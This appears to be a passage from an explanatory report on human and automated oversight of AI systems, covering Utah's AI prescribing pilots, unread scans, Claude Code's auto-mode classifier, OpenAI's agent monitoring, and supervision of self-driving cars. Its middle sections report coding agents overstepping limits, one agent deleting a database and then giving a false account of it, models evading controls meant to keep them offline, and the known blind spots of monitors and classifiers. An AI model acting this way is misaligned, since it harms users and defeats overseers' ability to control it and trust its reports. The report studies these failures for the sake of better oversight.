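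The second pilot began in October 2026 and covers first prescriptions for acne. Nolla Health's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The medicines are milder than many on Doctronic's list, but the AI has more to decide because no doctor has already found the treatment suitable.

| Doctor's role | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
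|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Checks a sample | 5–10% each month | A weekly sample |

Both schemes move from a human in the loop to after-the-fact review, which is a sensible way to gather evidence before taking a risk. However, the Doctronic protocol ties each step to the number of patients, not to a minimum rate of agreement between the doctors and the AI. The state can end the pilot at any time, but the protocol does not specify what result should lead it to do so.

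How the first 250 patients are counted also matters. If the count covers all the medicines on the list together, it averages little more than one patient per medicine, so the AI might start renewing a riskier one, such as the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, before a doctor had reviewed any of its renewals for that drug. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account of the pilot, instead describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The list has nine classes, so this would require up to 2,250 approvals and protect patients much better.

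Doctronic must tell the state every month how often its doctors agreed with the AI, and Utah has promised to publish the pilot's findings, according to MeriTalk SLG. A high rate of agreement could overstate how good the AI's decisions are, because the doctors may be anchored by the decisions they review, and they work with the company whose product they are judging. In a stronger test, outside doctors would decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's answer.

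The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers the acne pilot, also forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. That gives the company a reason to look for errors beyond the reviews it has promised.

### What a weekly sample can detect

Even a perfect early record doesn't rule out a fair number of mistakes. If doctors approve 100 prescriptions in a row and would have noticed any error, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500, the limit is 0.6%.

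From then on, the doctors see only a sample. Suppose that an AI issues 400 prescriptions a week and a doctor checks 20 of them, chosen at random. These numbers are illustrative. The chance that she finds at least one error in a given week is

1 − (1 − p·d)ⁿ

where p is the share of prescriptions that are wrong, d is her catch rate and n is the number she checks. The table assumes that she catches 60% of the errors in front of her, as in the insurance example.

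| Error rate | Wrong prescriptions a week | Chance of finding one in a week | Weeks until the chance reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 71% | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 11% | 25 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 1.2% | 250 |

The sample works well for detecting a sudden breakdown. If a software update pushed the error rate to 10%, the doctor would probably find out within a week or two, whereas most participants in the heart-sound trial did not notice that the AI they were using was failing. But at an error rate of 1%, about 100 patients would receive a wrong prescription before she could be 95% sure of having found one. An error that affects one patient in a thousand would more likely than not go undetected for the whole 12-month pilot.

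Doubling the number of checks only doubles the rate of finding errors, so a company that wanted to find the one-in-a-thousand error within six months would have to check nearly 200 prescriptions a week, about half of the total. It can do better by choosing which prescriptions to check. If a serious error is likely only in certain patients, such as those who might be pregnant, the doctor could review all of their prescriptions and a small random sample of the rest.

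Reports from outside the company also help. Pharmacists can see which of Doctronic's renewals came from an AI and can send any of them to a doctor, and the company must tell the state about complaints and any harm it learns of. But these reports depend on somebody noticing a problem. A patient whose acne cream does nothing may stop using it, and there is no equivalent of the Swedish two-year follow-up to reveal the mistake.

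### Scans that no doctor reads

A few systems are licensed to read scans without a doctor. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), an article in a radiology journal, gives the example of ChestLink, a chest X-ray system made by Oxipit. It has a sensitivity of 99.9% and the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. Agarwal and colleagues note that in the United States, the AI tools that regulators have approved for clinical decisions typically support a doctor rather than work alone.

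A sensitivity of 99.9% means that the system misses one in every thousand abnormal X-rays. A hospital also needs to know how many normal X-rays the system clears, because a system could reach 100% sensitivity by sending every image to a radiologist.

Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 X-rays are abnormal and the system wrongly clears three of them. If it also clears 2,000 normal X-rays, the radiologists' reading falls by 20%, and about one in 670 of the unread images shows an abnormality. If it clears only 200 normal ones, their reading falls by 2%, and about one in 68 of the unread images shows an abnormality. The seriousness of the missed conditions also matters, since a small tumour is more urgent than an old healed fracture.

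*Beyond autonomy* argues that medicine needs AI "teammates" and not AI doctors. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, however, the AI alone was more accurate than radiologists who had its help on X-rays where it was confident that nothing was wrong. The argument for teamwork is stronger when the AI is unsure, although the radiologists in that experiment did best on those cases without seeing its prediction.

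Leaving the clear cases to the AI makes its remaining mistakes very hard to find. In the better of the two examples, a radiologist would have to read nearly 1,300 of the 2,003 X-rays the AI cleared to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three missed abnormalities, even if she recognised every one she saw.

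## How are AI agents supervised, and can another AI do the checking?

An AI that reads a scan gives one answer, and a hospital can decide beforehand who will check it. An AI agent instead takes many actions in a row, and any of them may change something before a person sees the result. A coding agent, for example, searches a company's files, edits them, runs commands and hands over the finished work. One bad command can delete data that can't be recovered by reviewing the work later.

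Most of the evidence comes from software development. It made up nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface, according to a February 2026 Anthropic usage study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

### Permission for each action

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was built to ask for its user's approval before running a command or changing a file. This lets the user check every consequential step, but the requests interrupt other work, and a busy developer may get hundreds a day.

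Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for a whole task. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. That figure alone isn't enough evidence, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Similarly, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, even if they haven't found an error. Still, they can usually judge a plan from what they know about their own project, whereas a single command may make sense only to someone who has followed the commands before it.

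The steps users took to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic also measured how well people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

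The testers refused the dangerous commands 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had nothing of their own at risk. A developer whose customer records are at risk may read more carefully. But other features of the study probably made the task easier than real work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and each met a dangerous command within a single session. A real user may go weeks without seeing one, and the research on rare errors suggests that this would make the user more likely to miss it.

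The fall from 17% to 5% depends less on the artificial setting, because it is a comparison among testers. It may still overstate the effect of fatigue if the testers who clicked fastest were also the ones who reached 50 prompts.

The study compares catch rates only, so it leaves out how much harmless work the automated check stops.

### How the automated check works

Anthropic calls the arrangement "auto mode". Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, which sorted the agent's actions into three groups. Actions that can't change anything, such as opening a file, went ahead. Edits inside the project folder also went ahead, because developers keep a history of those files and can undo a change. Everything else, including most commands and web requests, went to a classifier, a second AI model that allowed or blocked each action.

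The classifier checks each action against a list of more than twenty forbidden kinds, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending internal data outside the company or switching off logging. It then assesses whether the user authorised the action. Any action the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has opened. This protects the classifier against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will process. A separate screen checks that material and adds a warning for the agent if something looks suspicious.

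The classifier has two stages. A quick filter, instructed to block when in doubt, examines each action, and a slower stage reasons about the actions the filter flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its staff's work, 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data.

| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Simulated leaks missed |
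|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage can only release actions that the filter has stopped, so it reduces the number of harmless actions blocked but also lets more overreaching actions through. For every 10,000 harmless actions, it cuts the number blocked from 850 to 40. Of 52 overreaching actions, about nine get through, compared with three or four with the filter alone.

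With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test may also understate the miss rate, because Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Changing the instructions to fix this did more harm than good. An attentive user would be better placed to catch these mistakes because she knows what she meant.

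When the system blocks an action, it normally gives the agent a reason and lets it look for a safer way to proceed, without asking the user. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user. An agent can therefore make several attempts at the same result. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three would succeed about 30% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the agent usually changes course and a classifier that blocks one attempt is likely to block a similar one.

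### From option to default

Anthropic strengthened the check before making it the default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding work and shared successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and its miss rate across the whole set fell from 12% to 7%. The new version also caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed and Apollo had withheld, so the improvement wasn't limited to examples Anthropic had seen.

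Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Anthropic models in auto mode. However, this is little evidence of how well the check works, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all attacks without it, with only 0.09% succeeding.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. The result agrees with the tester study but is weaker evidence.

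Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic left it optional for large organisations at first, to give administrators time to review it. In October it announced that the same arrangement would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

The company sells the product and designed most of these tests, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, themselves. Its engineers wrote that switching to the earlier version was "arguably a regression" for anyone carefully approving every action. The developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents.

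### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users had been moving away from step-by-step approval long before the default changed. The Decoder reports that in the February study, people new to Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for newcomers.

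In Anthropic's interpretation, users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand (human in the loop) and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong (human on the loop).

This is plausible, but the figures don't show how well experienced users supervise. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Many others happened because the agent was slow or the user already had what she needed. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they step in with context or a correction in about 3% of work steps, and nobody knows how many errors they let pass. The study also compares people at different levels of experience, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Settings explain some of the rise.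 Claude Code required manual approval unless users changed it, and Anthropic acknowledges, in text reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that people may simply have been adjusting the product to suit them.

The agent also stops by itself to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. Its most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its pauses). It asks for approval before acting in only 11% of them. These pauses help when the agent is unsure, but an agent that has confidently misunderstood its task will carry on without asking.

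On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. An organisation that reviewed according to the stakes would probably want more oversight of the complex tasks, but these involve many more actions, so approving each one is impractical.

### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Anthropic concluded from the usage study that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) attributes the same fatigue to the design of the agents. It is a position paper based on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

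In their account, someone using an agent has to get her own work done while supervising the agent, which produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than she can read them. Repeated approvals encourage quick, habitual judgements, and people don't easily switch to careful thought in the middle of a task. She also loses skill because the agent does the underlying work, as Bainbridge warned would happen to plant operators.

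AI agents create a danger that plant operators did not face. Developers often train models on people's reactions, and may count an approval as a success. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will reward confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. Future users will then check less, and their approvals will become a less reliable measure of quality.

The tester study directly supports this argument's claim about habitual approval. The claim about lost skill is less certain, because the colonoscopy studies disagree and much of the evidence on AI agents comes from users' own reports. The training loop is a reasoned prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential".

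One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but a tired reviewer may not read them, and an explanation can be wrong or anchor her judgement. A third objection is that well-designed AI will stop needing supervision. They answer that nobody has yet demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences cannot achieve it if the humans have stopped paying attention.

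Their remedies include limits on what an agent may do without approval, review of related actions in one batch, planted errors, enforced breaks and regular work without AI. They would also separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the work goes through. Coding agents usually lack this separation, because the person approving the commands is the one waiting for the result. The visual-search experiments give reasonable support for planted errors. Having reviewers record their own view first, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, did not help doctors using heart-sound software that was failing. They also suggest that employers watch for signs such as falling review times, but concede that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure instead of checking properly.

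Neither side defends a prompt for every command, and limits on what an agent may do alone are much like auto mode's list of forbidden actions. The two sides disagree about what the person needs once the prompts are gone. Anthropic expects her to step in when necessary and to review high-stakes changes herself. Mitchell and colleagues think she will do this badly unless the product and her employer keep her involved in the work, because she will have followed too little of it to judge a high-stakes change. The tester study cannot settle this, because it measured each person in a single session, and the loss Mitchell and colleagues describe would develop over months.

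### Reviewing the finished code

If nobody approves the individual commands, a person can still check the code before it goes into use, but the volume makes this difficult. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each user instruction set off about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, and a typical session had about four exchanges. At 240 words a minute, a reasonable speed for ordinary prose, reading the output of a typical session would take about 40 minutes.

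People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, based on an AI model's classification of the sessions. Someone reviewing the finished code therefore has to evaluate hundreds of choices they did not make. Users with more expertise in the task had more to read, because each of their instructions produced about 3,200 words, compared with 600 for novices.

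Faster agents give human reviewers more to check. Teams and companies that adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews. If total review time stays the same, each change gets a fifth less of it on average. The vehicle-software company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its engineers find finished changes waiting in the morning.

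*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people check a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used an agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the code was correct, and in two it had an obvious defect that made the automatic tests fail. In the other two it had a silent defect, so the code passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

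Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer that asked reviewers to flag work they felt unsure about would have heard about few of the missed defects.

The time participants spent on a task was a better sign of whether they had fixed the silent defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the missed defects. But participants also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, about 62% compared with 43%, which is consistent with stopping to read and think.

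More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against the idea that people will learn to supervise agents simply by using them.

An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, but the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions turned out. That fits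 the evidence on feedback, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

Reviewing finished code doesn't prevent damage that an agent does while working. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a live database and then gave a false account of it. Anthropic keeps an internal log of similar incidents, in which its agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. In each, the agent was pursuing the user's goal but went further than the user intended.

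The most serious case in 2026 happened at OpenAI in July. During an internal security evaluation, its models got around controls meant to keep them offline and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. An internal service that the agents had misused became unstable and went down, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

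### How AI companies watch their own agents

OpenAI tightened its rules after that incident. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. Each stage has different protections, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next. During research, when nobody can yet be confident how a model will behave, OpenAI depends mainly on isolating and monitoring it. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's code, so isolation offers less protection and the model's own good behaviour matters more.

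No team of people could follow all this activity, so other AI systems do most of the monitoring. They cover all internal work in which a model uses tools, and staff who use OpenAI's coding agent must normally run an automated reviewer that sends risky actions back to them. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Classifiers pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. In terms of the earlier cost model, c is small for the automated check on each action, and people review only the cases that the automated checks pick out.

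The monitors also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which Anthropic deliberately withholds from its classifier. A check on actions could stop a model that writes innocent reasoning and then runs a forbidden command, while reading the reasoning could reveal a harmful aim behind steps that look harmless one by one.

People decide how to respond to an alert, which can take much longer than detecting the problem. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent gained limited access to the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after 2.5 hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

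OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also stops the output if the control system itself fails. A faster switch would have made little difference in the September case, since nearly all the delay came before anybody used one. The Next Web describes a rule that addresses this delay more directly. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and the run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that time. If the person on duty is asleep or undecided, the job ends, whereas under ordinary on-the-loop supervision it would continue. The drawback is that false alarms interrupt work.

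Anthropic uses auto mode for all its own work with Claude Code and has published three cases in which the check stopped something serious. In one, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In another, a user asked for permission to view billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account. These cases show that the check can prevent expensive accidents, but they don't show how often it fails, because Anthropic selected them from its successes.

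### Can a second AI replace the reviewer?

The tester study gives a fairly clear answer for routine permission prompts. Anthropic reports how often the testers and the automated check disagreed, and the full comparison can be worked out from those figures.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

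Using both the check and the human testers would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone, so the testers added almost nothing. They refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where the organisation needed them most. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they caught six. Some commands were probably harder for both people and machines to recognise as dangerous.

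This result concerns tired people reviewing single commands in unfamiliar code. A user who knows her project has information that the check lacks, especially about what she authorised. She would add more if the system asked her about that, for instance whether she meant to delete the shared branches, than if it showed her another command to approve.

Adding more AI checkers also has limits. The earlier version of auto mode used one Anthropic model to check agents built on other Anthropic models, so the checker and the agent may have shared blind spots. In Shi and colleagues' data, a model's errors overlapped more with another model's errors than with people's. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier gives it some independence, but doesn't give it knowledge that both models lack.

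An AI can be a better peer reviewer of research than a human expert and still be a poor replacement. In October 2026, King and Worthington found that AI-written peer reviews were better than those by experts. In December, Wei and colleagues found that eight AI models together missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named. These findings are compatible because an AI's review may be more thorough and better argued than the expert's but leave out a problem that only the expert noticed.

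The second result also suggests that the eight models overlooked many of the same weaknesses. If their misses were independent, eight models that each found only 30% of the weaknesses would together miss about 6%. For independent misses to leave 33% to 47% unfound, each model would have to find only about one weakness in ten. More probably, each model finds a fair number of weaknesses, but the models mostly find the same ones.

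Human reviewers also disagree and miss points that other reviewers raise, and some of the weaknesses they name may be mistaken or trivial, so not every omission by the AI is an error. But an editor who replaced the experts with eight models because the AI reviews were better on average would lose some objections that none of the eight could raise, and could not tell from the AI reviews which ones were missing.

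## What do driverless and driver-assisted cars show?

Carmakers had to choose between constant human supervision and occasional human help before most software companies did, and cars on public roads now use both. With driver assistance, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when the system fails. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2 on a scale from the standards body SAE International. In a driverless service, nobody in the car is responsible for driving, and staff in a remote office help when the car sends a request.

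The driver of an assisted car is on the loop, often with only seconds to step in. The remote worker's job is closer to selective review, because she handles only the situations the car flags.

### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora's driverless trucks receive information or advice from remote specialists and act on it only when they find a safe way to do so, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

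Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, described a similar process in its letter to Markey. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its path, it sends a request to a pool of agents. An agent with the right certification answers a question or suggests a path, usually within seconds. The car stays in control throughout, checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect, and can reject it. The car resolves most requests itself before an agent answers.

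Tesla gives its staff more control than Waymo does, letting them drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo's staff can at most prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, they had never done so outside training.

About 70 Waymo agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, though some will be parked. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since relaxed the rule, according to a commentary quoted in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

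Waymo's ratio can't prove that its cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, although the commentary treats it as proof. Each request takes so little time that a few agents can answer many. Waymo provides about 2,400 rides an hour. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 an hour, or three to four per ride. The true number may be far lower, but all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

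Markey's staff also worry about transmission delays. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and an agent in the US, and 250 milliseconds if the agent is in the Philippines. Some research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But that research concerns people steering cars remotely, whereas a car that brakes for itself can usually wait for advice.

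Wrong advice is a more serious problem. Every company assured Markey that its cars would reject dangerous suggestions. Yet the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. A car requests help when its software cannot reliably determine what to do, so the software may also fail to detect bad advice.

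### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The rates were 0.67 and 3.77 per million miles, a difference of about 840 crashes. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less common.

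For its own cars, Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police reports and mileage data from the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises human drivers' injury-crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

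Waymo produces the figures itself, but other researchers can check them against public data. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues set out the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes*, an outside review of 45 serious crashes, found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel coming off, not a software error.

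The comparison still leaves out several things:

- The human figures exclude freeways, so the 82% applies to ordinary streets.
- Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.
- The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo may have a smaller advantage over a sober, attentive one.
- Harm without a crash doesn't count. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and such incidents rarely appear in the federal data, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*.

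### Freeways and construction zones

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The DMV called the repeated entry into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". It had already restricted the company after similar incidents in May, and Waymo's corrections had not solved the problem.

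Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide but continued to carry passengers on city streets. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). By the end of November, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one for a fault that had no fix yet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026).

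These incidents are compatible with an excellent crash record. Suppose Waymo's cars drove into a work zone once every 10 million miles, and one in 100 of those entries seriously injured a worker. Over 271 million miles, there would be about 27 entries and most likely no serious injuries. A regulator that waited for the danger to appear in the injury figures would act only after workers had been seriously injured.

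Remote staff offer limited protection here because the car has to detect that it needs help. A car that misidentifies a closed lane as open may drive in without alerting them. Cars running the same software can also repeat the same mistake, whereas one human driver's error at a work zone doesn't make the next driver more likely to make it.

### Watching a car that drives itself

People watch the road less as they get used to driver assistance. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers. After a month, those using one car's lane-centring system were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

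Two fatal crashes in 2024 involved BlueCruise, a Ford system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a stationary car and killed its driver. In Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stationary cars and killed both drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford driver nor BlueCruise braked or steered before impact.

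In San Antonio, the driver had spent most of the last five seconds looking at the car's central screen. A camera monitored her gaze, but the system warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, during which the car would travel about 550 feet. A brief glance at the road reset the timer. The system also couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

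Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control did not slow for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, because it might otherwise mistake a sign or bridge for a car and brake suddenly. The separate emergency braking system was also unlikely to respond under those conditions. This left the driver with the particularly difficult task of braking for stopped vehicles at high speed, which is close to Bainbridge's irony that the operator keeps the tasks the designer couldn't automate. Ford's concern about false alarms was reasonable, but the owner's manual did not specifically tell drivers about the 65 mph limit.

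The Philadelphia crash had other causes too. The driver had been drinking and was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. In both cases, the driver ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicles moments earlier, although in Philadelphia that driver then lost control and hit a barrier. An attentive driver might have avoided the crashes, but would have had little time to react.

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring and asked Ford to make its system detect repeated short distractions. The NTSB can only recommend such changes, and when it reported in March 2026, the United States still had no performance standard for driver monitoring.

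NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives the car but requires the driver's constant attention. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect that its cameras' visibility was poor or gave no warning until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine.

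In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and is one of three investigations into the system, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

Nobody can calculate reliable crash rates for driver assistance from the federal reports. A manufacturer that reports few crashes may not know about others. Tesla accounts for about 85% of reported incidents, largely because its cars automatically send the company data about crashes. Ford learned of one of the two BlueCruise crashes from a message board and of the other from an NTSB inquiry.

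### The Tempe crash

Professional test drivers can also stop paying attention. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB concluded that Vasquez had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact.

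The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had recently cut the crew from two people to one. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause but also faulted Uber for supervising its test drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

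Only Vasquez, who was behind the wheel, was held criminally responsible. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

### The verdict against Tesla

A Florida jury divided responsibility differently in a civil case. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control.

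In August 2025, jurors found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. They awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

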